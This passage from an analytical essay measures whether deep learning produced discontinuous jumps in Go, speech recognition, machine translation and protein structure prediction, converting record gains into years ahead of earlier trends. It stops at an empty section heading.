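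Most of the mismatch lies between strong amateurs and the weaker professionals. Fan Hui's rating was 2,908, or 4.3 stones above Crazy Stone, but on computer-go.info's scale a 2-dan professional is less than one stone above an amateur 6 dan. Professional ranks, which Yudkowsky asked about, seem to be compressed in Elo too, though less than in stones. Fan and Ke Jie were seven ranks and roughly 800 points apart, or about half a stone per rank instead of a third. However, the link between the programs' ratings and those of professionals is weak, because it depends mainly on AlphaGo's ten games against Fan and five against Lee.

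By the end of the exchange, Christiano's best guess was that AlphaGo Zero had come a decade early, which is what Yudkowsky had claimed in 2016 about a much weaker program. Christiano still considered AlphaGo Fan close to trend after accounting for computing power. Yudkowsky offered no number of his own in 2021. He still thought that going from amateur 5 dan to the top professional level in four years was a huge leap, and he doubted that the earlier programs had really been 5 dan except under narrow conditions such as fast games. They also disagreed about how far the lessons of Go apply to other technologies, since Christiano thought the jump was possible largely because so few people had worked on the game before.

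## Speech recognition and its long error record

Speech researchers got their first large gains from deep networks about a year before AlexNet, and their field's test results go back much further than ImageNet's. The usual measure is the word error rate. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* gives the example of a speaker who says "the cat sat on the mat" and a program that writes "cat is on the big mat". The program dropped one word, replaced another and added a third, so it made three errors in six spoken words, a rate of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% because a program can add any number of words.

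### The older design and what the network replaced

From the 1970s, most recognisers combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures. These systems cut a recording into short frames, one every hundredth of a second, and describe each frame with a few dozen numbers. The hidden Markov model treats each speech sound, or phone, as a chain of states, typically three. A state can last for several frames, so the model can handle both fast and slow speech. The states are "hidden" because the system receives only the sound and has to infer which state produced it.

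Each state has its own Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves that gives the probability of any particular frame if the speaker is in that state. A dictionary links phones to words, and a language model estimates how likely each sequence of words is. The program then searches for the words that best fit both the sound and the language model. A phone sounds different depending on its neighbours, so a good system needs thousands of states. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) describes the University of Cambridge's 2002 system, which used about 6,000 states with 28 curves each in its main models.

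Deep networks replaced only the mixtures. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, explain that the network looks at several neighbouring frames together, often eleven, and estimates the probability of every state. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, so the program divides by how common each state is:

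P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) / P(state)

The rest of the recogniser could stay as it was. The old system also supplied the network's training labels by matching each recording to its transcript and assigning every frame a state for the network to predict.

Mixtures were an inefficient way to describe speech. A few numbers define the surface of a sphere, but a mixture needs a very large number of simple curves to describe it. Hinton and colleagues argue that speech has a similarly simple hidden structure, because a speaker produces it by moving a small number of controls. A mixture also assumes that a single curve generated each frame, so it handles two simultaneous sounds badly. Researchers had tried neural networks with one hidden layer two decades earlier, but these did not beat mixtures by enough to replace them. The computers and training methods of the time could not handle deeper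 networks.

### The NIST record and the plateau

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested speech recognition systems on telephone conversations. Many of the calls came from Switchboard, a collection of conversations between strangers on a set topic. According to ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University, the best system in the first full evaluation, in April 1995, got 43% of words wrong. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) gives the results for 2003 and 2004.

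| Date | Calls in the test | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 1995 | Switchboard | 43% |
| Autumn 1997 | Switchboard-II, a later collection | 35.1% |
| April 2002 | Switchboard, Switchboard-II and mobile calls | 23.9% |
| Spring 2003 | New test set | 20.4% |
| Autumn 2004 | The 2003 test set again | 16.1% |

An even earlier figure, about 78% in 1993, makes a poor starting point because it comes from work that aimed to identify topics and speakers and used only a small part of Switchboard for training. From 1995 to 2002 the error fell by 2.7 percentage points a year, or 8% a year in relative terms. This probably understates the progress, since the 2002 test included harder calls. On the test's original Switchboard calls alone, the Cambridge system's error was 19.8%, which implies a fall of 3.3 points, or 10%, a year.

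These figures show no plateau. IBM's 2004 system made a fifth fewer errors than the best system of eighteen months earlier, partly because it was trained on about ten times as much speech. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, report a similar improvement of 22.8% over their 2003 system, on another set of calls.

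NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists no telephone test after October 2004, and its evaluations from 2005 to 2009 covered only meetings. EARS, the US military research programme behind the IBM work, also ended in 2004. So the plateau that people remember from the 2000s partly reflects a gap in testing. Progress may well have slowed too, but these tests can't show by how much.

In January 2012 the speech researcher Roger Moore argued that progress was slowing. According to Grace, he thought error rates on conversational speech seemed to be approaching a floor of 20 to 50%. The best systems were already below that floor on ordinary telephone calls. Cambridge had reached 16.4% in 2002 on Switchboard calls from NIST's 2000 test, and IBM had reached 16.1% on the 2003 calls. Moore's range makes more sense for meetings and other difficult recordings. He had good reason to expect slow progress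 from the old methods, because their error rates fell by roughly equal steps each time the training data grew by the same factor. Grace extrapolates from a 2003 paper of Moore's that transcribing broadcast news without errors would take 600,000 to 10 million hours of speech.

### From TIMIT to Switchboard

Deep networks first succeeded on TIMIT, a small set of recorded sentences on which researchers could try many designs with few resources. The task is to identify phones (individual speech sounds) rather than words. In 2009 a group at the University of Toronto began to beat the best published results on TIMIT, but at about the same time another team achieved a similar improvement by refining the older methods.

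Hinton and colleagues compare later results on the 192 sentences of TIMIT's core test. The best system using mixtures, the older method, had a phone error rate of 21.7%. A deep network had an error rate of 22.4% with the same kind of input and 20.7% with a rawer description of the sound. Mixtures work poorly with the rawer description because its numbers are strongly correlated, but this correlation isn't a problem for networks. The network's lead was therefore about one percentage point.

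The next test used spoken queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine. With 24 hours of training speech, a deep network got 69.6% of sentences entirely right, compared with 63.8% for a strong mixture system, so it got 16% fewer sentences wrong.

The result that people remember is from Seide, Li and Yu (2011). In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, they trained a network on 309 hours of Switchboard calls and tested it on part of NIST's 2003 set. The mixture system they started from had a word error rate of 27.4%. Replacing the mixtures with a network of seven hidden layers lowered the rate to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third. On four other tasks less like the training calls, the network cut errors by 22 to 28%.

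In 2012 Hinton and colleagues from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint review covering five large-vocabulary tasks from three of the groups. The networks did well against highly tuned mixture systems on all five tasks, and on some they beat the best earlier results by a large margin. The Switchboard gain is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke of one laboratory or one test.

The review also shows that pretraining, a supposedly essential step, mattered little. In this step, the Toronto group trained each layer to model the sounds without labels before training the whole network to recognise states. On Switchboard, pretraining lowered the error by less than one point.

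### The 2011 gain in years

The table shows the network's 8.9-point gain on Switchboard divided by three earlier rates of progress, which expresses the gain in years. There is no elapsed time to subtract, because the two systems came from the same paper and used the same training speech.

| Earlier progress used as the baseline | Points a year | Fall a year | Years early, raw scale | Years early, logarithmic scale |
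|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2002, all calls in the 2002 test | 2.7 | 8% | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 1995–2002, original Switchboard calls only | 3.3 | 10% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Spring 2003 to autumn 2004, same calls | 2.9 | 15% | 3.1 | 2.5 |

This is about the size of AlexNet's jump, and srconstantin likewise counts the 2011 result as a discontinuity. On the four less closely matched tasks, the gain equals three to four years of progress at 8% a year.

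But the best systems in 2011 could do better than 27.4%. They made several passes through each recording, adapted to the speaker's voice and combined the output of different models, whereas the mixture system behind that figure made one pass and did not adapt. In IBM's 2004 system, these methods cut the error on the full 2003 test set from 28.0% after the first pass to 16.1% in the final output.

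Hinton and colleagues also give a result for a combination of several such systems, trained on 2,000 hours of speech. Its error was 18.6%, compared with 18.5% for the deep network on the same calls. The network's gain over that combination was 0.1 percentage points, or two to three weeks of progress at the rate of 1995 to 2002. There was therefore no jump in 2011 by the usual test of a discontinuity, which compares records.

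This comparison puts the network at a disadvantage, because it used less than a sixth of the training speech and only one pass. More speech greatly improved the older systems, though with diminishing returns. Hain and colleagues found that trebling their training data from 20 hours cut the error by more than four points, and trebling it again cut it by only 1.6. The network matched a result that had previously taken far more data and a much more complicated system, which was a large advance in method and left much room for improvement once people trained networks on more speech.

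A baseline taken from the supposed plateau gives the opposite answer. If errors had been falling by only half a point a year, 8.9 points would be 18 years of progress, a moderate discontinuity in AI Impacts' terms. If they had not been falling at all, the gain would be infinitely many years early. No telephone test measured the rate between 2004 and 2011, so both figures are only illustrations. AI Impacts' method would normally keep the older rate through a stall, and on that basis speech recognition was late. At 8% a year, IBM's 16.1% would have fallen to about 9% by the summer of 2011. (On the raw scale, the trend from 1995 to 2002 would have taken the error to zero around 2010, so it can't be a good guide for this long.)

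### Level with human transcribers

In 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their speech recogniser had reached human parity on the Switchboard calls from NIST's 2000 test. Interactive AI Magazine gives its error rate as 5.8% on those calls and 11% on CallHome, a set of calls between relatives and close friends. Professional transcribers hired by Microsoft had error rates of 5.9% and 11.3% on the same recordings. Microsoft's previous result on the Switchboard calls, earlier that year, was 6.3%, so the milestone was an improvement of half a percentage point that brought the error rate just below the transcribers'.

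The human error rate is uncertain. A 2009 NIST chart, which IARPA's *Babel Overview* (2011) reproduces, puts it at 2 to 4%. Researchers had long cited 4% for Switchboard, but that figure goes back to a "personal communication" that nobody can check. In 2017 IBM's system reached 5.5%, and IBM concluded from its own measurements that people were still better. Microsoft reported 5.1% that August. According to Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling services, two careful transcribers disagree on 4.1 to 4.5% of words in telephone conversations.

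The long-run trend can be measured from Cambridge's 2002 error rate of 16.4%, apparently on the same Switchboard calls. The error then fell by about 7% a year to 5.1% in August 2017, slightly more slowly than the 8% a year between 1995 and 2002. At the old rate it would have reached 5.1% in early 2016, about a year and a half sooner. Cambridge used these calls while developing its system, so 16.4% may be slightly too low. Even so, deep networks seem to have brought speech recognition back towards its old trend rather than far above it.

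If progress in the years before 2011 was as slow as people remember, most of that recovery must have come afterward. In the extreme case, the record was still 16.4% in August 2011, and the error fell by 18% a year over the next six years. This would be a change of slope, with errors falling about twice as fast as in the 1990s.

Later work brought the error on these calls down to 4.3%. But most of the speakers in the test also appear in the training data, so the figure is weaker evidence of how well a program handles a new voice.

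### Harder speech

When Microsoft announced the 5.1% result, it listed noisy rooms, distant microphones and accented speech among the problems it had not solved. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (awni, 2017) argued that recognisers worked for some people most of the time, but not yet for everyone all the time.

By 2026 the easiest tests left little room for improvement. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026) reports error rates below 2% for strong systems on clear audiobook recordings and below 4% on more difficult ones. It reports much higher rates for CHiME-6, a 2020 contest that used recordings of dinner parties, where people talked over one another, far from the microphones. Most entrants had error rates above 50% when their programs also had to work out who was speaking.

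Also in 2020, researchers tested three commercial systems on 50 real customer service calls. The systems had error rates of 16.5 to 19.2%, compared with 10.2 to 11.6% on Switchboard. Today's systems may do much better on such calls, but Kili Technology reports that nobody has repeated the measurement with current models. Legal restrictions prevented the researchers from releasing the recordings.

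Scoring rules can affect the error rate as much as the recordings do. In one comparison that Kili Technology describes, changing the rules cut a system's error from 10.18% to 6.43% on the same audio. If error falls 8% a year, that drop equals five and a half years of progress, more than the deep network gained in 2011.

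## Machine translation and the arrival of neural systems

Neural networks overtook older machine translation methods in 2016, about five years after they did the same in speech recognition. They had started out behind in translation, so the yearly results also show them catching up.

The standard method until then was phrase-based translation. The program learns from a large collection of texts and their translations which short runs of words tend to correspond. It divides a new sentence into such phrases, replaces each with a candidate translation, and may put the results in a different order. Several separate models then score each possible translation *t* of the source sentence *s*. One judges how well the phrases match, another the new word order, and another how natural the result is as a piece of the target language. The program looks for the translation with the highest weighted total:

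score(s, t) = λ₁h₁(s, t) + λ₂h₂(s, t) + λ₃h₃(s, t) + …

Each *h* is one model's score and each λ is its weight. Sennrich (2018) writes in *Neural Machine Translation* that research on these systems mostly meant designing more such scores.

A neural system learns the whole task with one network. It writes the translation a word at a time, and each choice depends on the source sentence and the words already written:

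P(t | s) = P(t₁ | s) × P(t₂ | t₁, s) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂, s) × …

Early versions compressed the source sentence into a single list of numbers, and their quality fell on long sentences. An earlier talk, Sennrich (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation*, explains how a mechanism called attention removed this bottleneck. The network keeps a separate list of numbers, *v*, for every source word. Before writing each new word, it computes a weighted average of them:

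c = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …

The weights α add up to one, and the network recalculates them at every step, so it can draw on different parts of the source sentence as it translates.

### How BLEU works

The usual score for translations is BLEU, which IBM developed. NIST (2008) describes it as a measure of the word sequences that a translation shares with one or more high-quality human translations, called references. The standard version is

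BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the program's output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for runs of two words, and so on. *B* lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference and is otherwise 1. The result lies between 0 and 1, but researchers usually multiply it by 100 and report it in BLEU points.

One of Sennrich's examples is a German sentence with the reference "There he was attacked again by his original attacker and another male". Edinburgh's neural system wrote "There he was attacked again by the racket and another male person". Ignoring punctuation, 9 of its 12 words match, as do 7 of 11 two-word runs, 5 of 10 three-word runs and 3 of 9 four-word runs. The lengths are equal, so B is 1 and

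BLEU = (9/12 × 7/11 × 5/10 × 3/9)^(1/4) = 0.53

That score is very high, even though the translation mistakenly describes a racket attacking somebody. The German word *Schläger* can mean an attacker, a racket or a club. The phrase-based system wrote "There, he was at the club and another male person attacked again", which scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Single sentences often score zero, so evaluators add up the matches over a whole test set before they calculate BLEU.

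### Two points were hard to win

NIST, which also ran the speech tests, evaluated machine translation from 2001 to 2012. The texts usually changed between evaluations, but NIST kept one "progress test" secret so that teams could take it again. In NIST (2009), the contractor BBN's Arabic-to-English score rose from 41.9 to 43.8 in a year, and the best Chinese-to-English score rose from 30.6 to 32.3. NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012) gives best scores of 49.5 and 33.7 on what appear to be the same two tests. The gains over four years average 1.9 points a year for Arabic and 0.8 for Chinese.

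These rates fit the impression of people in the field. Grace quotes an email from the computer scientist Ernest Davis about a researcher whose system scored 37 BLEU points when the competition scored 35. Davis was not very impressed, but his colleague Ralph Grishman, a specialist, told him that two points were "really hard" to get.

Scores on different texts can't be plotted as a single trend, because the same system can score differently on each. BBN's 2012 Arabic system scored 49.5 on the old progress test and 40.9 on a newer set of texts.

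The other long record comes from WMT, a yearly contest that began in 2006. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) compared the best entries of 2007 and 2012 in seven language directions. To correct for changes in the difficulty of the texts, they had one current system translate both years' texts and added the drop in its score to the measured gain. The best entries' average BLEU rose only 2.1 points in five years, but the current system scored 11.4 points lower on the 2012 texts than on those from 2007, so the corrected gain was 13.5 points, or 2.7 a year.

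Most of that gain therefore comes from the correction, which may be too large. On Czech to English, the current system scored 52.3 on the 2007 texts and 25.0 on the 2012 texts, possibly because its training data included the older texts, which had been public for years. On English to German, the gain was 2.6 points (0.5 a year) before the correction and 7.5 points (1.5 a year) after it.

### Edinburgh's systems from 2013 to 2017

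The University of Edinburgh entered several kinds of system in WMT every year, and Sennrich scored them all on the 2013 English-to-German texts. The syntax-based systems in the table are related to the phrase-based ones but also use the grammatical structure of the sentence. The 2015 neural system came from the University of Montréal.

| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
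| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 (Montréal) |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| 2017 | – | – | 26.0 |

In 2016 the neural system beat the previous year's best score by 2.7 points. The next table converts this gain into years using AI Impacts' method. The second row compares the neural system only with phrase-based systems, which raises the gain to 3.9 points.

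| Earlier progress used as the baseline | Points a year | Years of progress | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh's best older system, 2013–2015 | 0.85 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Edinburgh's phrase-based systems, 2013–2015 | 0.25 | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| Best WMT entries, 2007–2012, corrected for difficulty | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Best WMT entries, 2007–2012, uncorrected | 0.52 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The jump was probably between one and four years. The figure of nearly 15 years depends on leaving out the syntax-based systems, as Sennrich did in the version of the chart he showed in 2018. Even without those systems, the neural system is only eight years ahead if the phrase-based baseline runs to 2016 instead of 2015.

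Results on the 2016 texts, which were new to every system, were similar. Edinburgh's neural system scored 34.2 and its syntax-based system 30.6, a lead of 12%, the same as on the 2013 texts. There is little sign that progress sped up afterwards. The 1.3-point gain in 2017 was somewhat more than the old yearly rate and moved the neural system from 2.2 to 2.7 years ahead of the trend.

### Starting behind and overtaking

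Neural translation went from well below the record to well above it within about a year. In a 2018 talk, Sennrich showed what produced this improvement, using a different set of English-to-German texts. The best syntax-based system scored 24.4 on that set.

A neural system that worked with whole words scored 22.0. Its vocabulary was fixed, and it translated "indoor temperature" as the German for "indoor pool". Splitting rare words into smaller pieces let it build *Innentemperatur* from parts in its vocabulary, and raised the score to 22.8. Another version, which averaged four networks, scored 23.6.

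The largest gain came from German text that had no English counterpart. Phrase-based systems had always used such text to judge whether their output sounded natural, but the neural systems had learned only from translated pairs. Adding German sentences with the English side left blank gave a score of 24.6. Edinburgh's team then had a program translate the German sentences into English and trained the network on the resulting pairs, a technique called back-translation. This gave 26.5. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports that these and other refinements together added 4.3 to 11.2 points to the scores of the team's plain neural systems.

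Under AI Impacts' method, the jump is the 2.7 points by which neural systems beat the old record, not the 5.8 points they gained between 2015 and 2016. That seems right for measuring how far the field got ahead of its trend, but it makes the size of the jump depend on how often anyone measures performance. In the experiments just described, the first neural version to pass the older method did so by 0.2 points. If WMT had been held monthly, the record might have risen in several small steps.

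The slow start matters more for whether people could have seen the change coming. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the better one. Neural translation fits this argument, since a weaker version was visible in 2015. The warning was short, though, and people might have interpreted it differently at the time. Sennrich calls Montréal's entry in the 2015 contest "competitive", so it may have been closer to the older systems on other texts than the score of 18.9 suggests.

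### Fluency and meaning

Human raters found a larger improvement in fluency than BLEU scores indicated, but hardly any in adequacy. At WMT in 2016, raters gave translations into English from four languages separate scores out of 100 for fluency (is this good English?) and adequacy (does it keep the meaning?). Sennrich compares Edinburgh's neural system with Online-B, an anonymous commercial service. The table averages the scores across the four languages and divides the neural system's lead by the yearly gains that Graham and colleagues measured between 2007 and 2012.

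| Measure | Neural system's lead | Years of progress, corrected rate | Years of progress, uncorrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 8.7 | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Adequacy | 0.95 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| BLEU | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

These figures are rough, because Online-B was not the best older system in every language and the earlier rates come from a partly different set of languages. Still, the gap between the two systems equals four to ten years of progress in fluency but less than one year in BLEU. Romanian accounts for much of the difference, because Online-B led by 5.3 BLEU points there but the official human ranking ranked the two systems equally. On English to Russian, people ranked a rule-based program with a BLEU score of 22.3 above neural and statistical systems that scored up to 26.2.

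Other comparisons also found the clearest gains in grammar and word order. Sennrich reports a 2016 analysis by Bentivogli and colleagues in which people corrected the output of both kinds of system. They had to replace, insert or delete 28.3 words per hundred for a phrase-based system and 21.7 for a neural one, about a quarter fewer. Corrections to word order fell by more than half, from 3.5 to 1.5. *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation* (2017) reports that neural systems produced more fluent and better ordered output in nine language directions but did poorly on very long sentences.

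Choosing the right meaning of a word remained difficult. On a test of about 7,000 sentences with ambiguous German nouns, Edinburgh's 2016 system selected the correct translation 83.5% of the time, and a combination of Edinburgh's 2017 networks did so 87.9% of the time. People were correct about 96% of the time.

### Google's system and the parity claim

Later in 2016 Google introduced a neural version of its translation service. Its BLEU scores were 40.4 for English to French and 26.3 for English to German, on different texts from those in Edinburgh's series. The human ratings drew more attention. Google reported that the new system closed about 60 to 87% of the ratings gap between the old system and human translators, depending on the language pair. Converting that into years of progress would require knowing how fast the old service had been closing the gap. The raters also saw isolated,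 fairly simple sentences.

In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity on Chinese-to-English news, two years after making a similar claim for speech. Samuel Läubli, who wrote a reply with Sennrich and Martin Volk, told the trade publication Slator that the title of Microsoft's paper was "a bit bold". In his view, Microsoft had shown only that bilingual people who were not professional translators gave similar scores to isolated sentences translated by the system and by professionals.

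Raters miss some kinds of error when they see sentences in isolation. Sennrich gives the example "I made a decision. Please respect it." French has a feminine and a masculine word for "decision", and the pronoun in the second sentence must match the one the translator chose. A rater who sees only the second sentence can't tell whether it does. Läubli and his colleagues found that professional translators preferred the human version more strongly when comparing whole documents than when comparing single sentences. In another reply, Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that many of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which made them easier to translate back.

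Even an undisputed claim of human parity would not be evidence of a jump, because a steadily improving system also reaches human level at some point.

### The contests of 2025 and 2026

Large language models have since taken over much of the field. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) has the subtitle "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) has the subtitle "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes an extended version of the 2024 test as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 test as much harder.

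Entries in the 2026 contest often used language models in several rounds. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a model write a series of translations, each an attempt to refine the last. Other models then compared the translations in pairs and chose the best by vote.

These systems are hard to compare with human translators. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the entries with an automatic judge. Human translators who corrected machine output had the best average rank, 1.3, while those who translated from scratch averaged 13.3, behind the strongest programs. The first group may have translated better, but the judge may also have given better ranks to translations that stay close to the wording of the source, as corrected machine output tends to.

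Nobody can extend Edinburgh's series to these systems with much confidence. WMT (2026) specified that any references for the 2026 texts would be corrected or automatically selected machine translations, so a BLEU score would partly measure resemblance to other programs' output. In their preliminary ranking for 2025, WMT's organisers warned that newer automatic scores might favour systems that use similar scoring programs to choose among their own candidate translations. Cohere's researchers found that two of the leading newer scores no longer agreed well with human judgments.

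The contest's human ratings can't easily measure progress from year to year either. WMT's plans for 2026 called for raters to compare competing translations. Graham and colleagues had dropped this method in 2014 because it ranks systems within a year but doesn't measure how much they improved on those of earlier years.

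## AlphaFold and the protein structure contests

Protein structure predictions can be scored more reliably than translations, because laboratory experiments can show the right answer. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines its function. As DeepMind recounts in *AlphaFold* (2020), the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in 1972 that a protein's sequence of amino acids should fully determine its shape. In principle, a program could then compute the shape from the sequence, but there are too many possible shapes to try them all. Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take 10^300. Determining a shape by experiment can take years, and by 2020 researchers had determined about 170,000 structures, compared with 180 million sequences.

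### How the contest works

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994, and it has taken place every two years since. Experimenters supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they have determined, or are about to determine, but have not published. Entrants usually have three weeks to send in predicted structures. The assessors don't know who made which prediction, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019).

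Many of the proteins in CASP resemble one with a known structure, which a program can use as a template. The hard targets, called free modelling targets, have no template that a sequence search can find.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a tenth of a nanometre) of their true positions, once the scorer has fitted the predicted and true structures together as closely as possible. The other terms use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A random prediction typically scores between 20 and 30. Predictions that score above about 50 usually have the right overall fold, and those above about 75 usually also have many of the atomic details right. Moult informally treats a score of around 90 as competitive with experiment.

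### From stagnation to AlphaFold

| Year | Best score on hard targets | Best precision of predicted contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | about 20 | – |
| 2002–2012 | roughly flat | 20% or a little more |
| 2014 | slightly higher | 27% |
| 2016 | about 40 | 47% |
| 2018 | about 60 (AlphaFold) | 74% |
| 2020 | 87 (AlphaFold 2) | 75% |

The last column shows how the flat years ended. Two amino acids far apart in the chain may touch in the folded protein. If one mutates, say from a negative to a positive charge, the protein may keep its shape only if the other changes too. Researchers can therefore line up the sequences of related proteins from many species and look for pairs of positions that tend to change together, since these are probably in contact.

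For years this worked badly, partly because correlations spread. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also change together without touching. Statistical methods that considered all pairs at once removed much of this effect. They helped a little in 2014 and a great deal in 2016. Deep learning then raised precision again in 2018. The networks treated the table of possible contacts as an image and used ResNet's residual design.

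AlphaFold, DeepMind's 2018 entry, predicted distances instead of contacts. For each pair of amino acids, its network gave a probability to every distance in a range. In outline, the program then scored any candidate shape by

V = −Σ log(P / P₀)

The sum runs over all pairs. P is the network's probability for the pair's distance in the candidate shape, and P₀ is a reference probability that corrects for distances that are common anyway. The program adjusted the shape step by step to minimize V plus a conventional physics term. DeepMind had tried more complicated ways to assemble the protein and switched to this one halfway through the contest.

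### About two contests' worth

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who also entered the 2018 contest, soon afterwards called the gain "roughly two CASPs in one" in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018). He estimated it at about 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, improved by almost exactly that average. AlQuraishi warned against relying much on these figures, since the baseline covered only two intervals and the difficulty of the targets varies. The organisers, however, found very little difference in difficulty between the hard targets of 2014, 2016 and 2018.

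AlphaFold's ideas were also close to what other groups were doing. A few weeks before the results came out, Jinbo Xu released a method that predicted distances, but it used a simple procedure to fold the protein. Zhang's group had a sophisticated folding procedure but still predicted contacts rather than distances. AlQuraishi thought that without AlphaFold the field might have combined the two approaches by the 2020 contest. That would put AlphaFold about two years early.

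He also pointed out that the best score had risen by about as much between 2014 and 2016, from a lower starting point, and that this had generated few headlines.

### What changed in AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 was a new design. The 2018 program, like its rivals, first reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs of positions. AlphaFold 2 gives the network the sequences themselves. It uses attention, the mechanism that had transformed machine translation, to give more weight to the sequences and pairs that matter most for each part of the protein, so it can ignore unrelated sequences included by mistake and detect patterns involving more than two positions. The network passes information back and forth between the sequences and a table of all pairs of amino acids, refining both.

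The network also produces the final three-dimensional shape itself, and its last part works directly on positions in space. Earlier programs needed an extra step to find a compromise between separately predicted distances, which can contradict one another. In AlphaFold 2, training adjusts the whole system to reduce errors in the finished shape. According to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, the program feeds its output back in for three further rounds. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, an attendee's account of the 2020 conference, describes charts in which first predictions often scored 70 to 80 and later ones passed 90.

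In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi guessed that the direct use of sequences was the most important change, though DeepMind had released few details at the time. Training data can't explain AlphaFold2's lead, because the 170,000 structures it was trained on were public. Training took a few weeks on 128 processor cores, which DeepMind called relatively modest, though it was a lot for a university group. AlQuraishi had already credited much of DeepMind's 2018 result to a well-funded team that could try ideas quickly.

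### The two jumps in years

The next table converts both gains into years. The middle row uses AlQuraishi's estimate that AlphaFold's 20 points were 1.8 times the usual gain, which implies a usual gain of about 11 points per contest, or 5.6 a year. The last row uses the rate from 2014 to 2016, which was about the same as from 2016 to 2018.

| Earlier progress used as the baseline | Points a year | AlphaFold, years early | AlphaFold 2, years early |
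|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2016 | 0.9 | 20 | 28 |
| 2012–2016 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 2014–2016 | 10 | 0 | 0.7 |

With the long baseline, both results are moderate discontinuities in AI Impacts' terms, and together they put the field 48 years ahead of trend. Neither is close to ten years ahead with the 2012–2016 baseline, and the two together are about four and a half years ahead.

The shorter baseline seems more reasonable. The rate for 1994 to 2016 averages a decade of stagnation with a burst of progress at the end, and by 2018 nobody following contact prediction would have expected the stagnation to return. AI Impacts' practice of leaving out earlier flat periods also supports the shorter baseline. Still, two intervals are little evidence, and the long-baseline figures depend heavily on rounded scores. If the best score in 2016 was 45 rather than 40, AlphaFold was 11 years early on the long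 baseline instead of 20.

Scores on all targets, including easy ones, give another long baseline. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* puts the best median at 47 in 1994 and around 60 in 2002, after which it stagnated. AlphaFold 2 ended the stall in 2020 with a score of 92.4. If the best median had kept rising at the early rate of 1.6 points a year, it would have reached that score in about 2022, only two years later.

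### AlQuraishi's reassessment

AlQuraishi reacted much more strongly than these figures suggest. In 2018 he had extrapolated the trend, adjusted for AlphaFold's result, to an average of about 85 on hard targets by 2022, though he doubted that it would continue without new ideas. AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 87 on those targets in 2020. He had also privately expected that scores above 90 for most proteins would not come until the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind considered the problem solved, he assumed a median of about 80. After learning the real figure, he wrote that he had never expected "to see a scientific advance so rapid".

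He rejected the popular comparison with the 2012 ImageNet result, which he considered incremental next to AlphaFold 2. He thought a closer match would be reaching ImageNet's 2020 accuracy in 2012. That would make AlphaFold 2 about eight years early, which is also the gap between 2020 and the year he had forecast for the fine details.

The trend and the forecast differ because AlQuraishi expected the last gains to be the slowest. On the GDT scale, the step from 60 to 87 is only slightly larger than the step from 40 to 60, but a program that scores 60 has the fold roughly right, while one that scores 87 has most of the details. Both AlQuraishi and CASP's organisers had thought that getting the details right might require simulating the physics of the molecule. In 2008 the organisers added a separate contest for refining rough predictions, because they assumed that learning from known structures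 would never be enough for atomic accuracy. AlQuraishi's forecast of eight years is therefore evidence about expectations, though informed ones, since he had plotted the trend.

### A score that runs out

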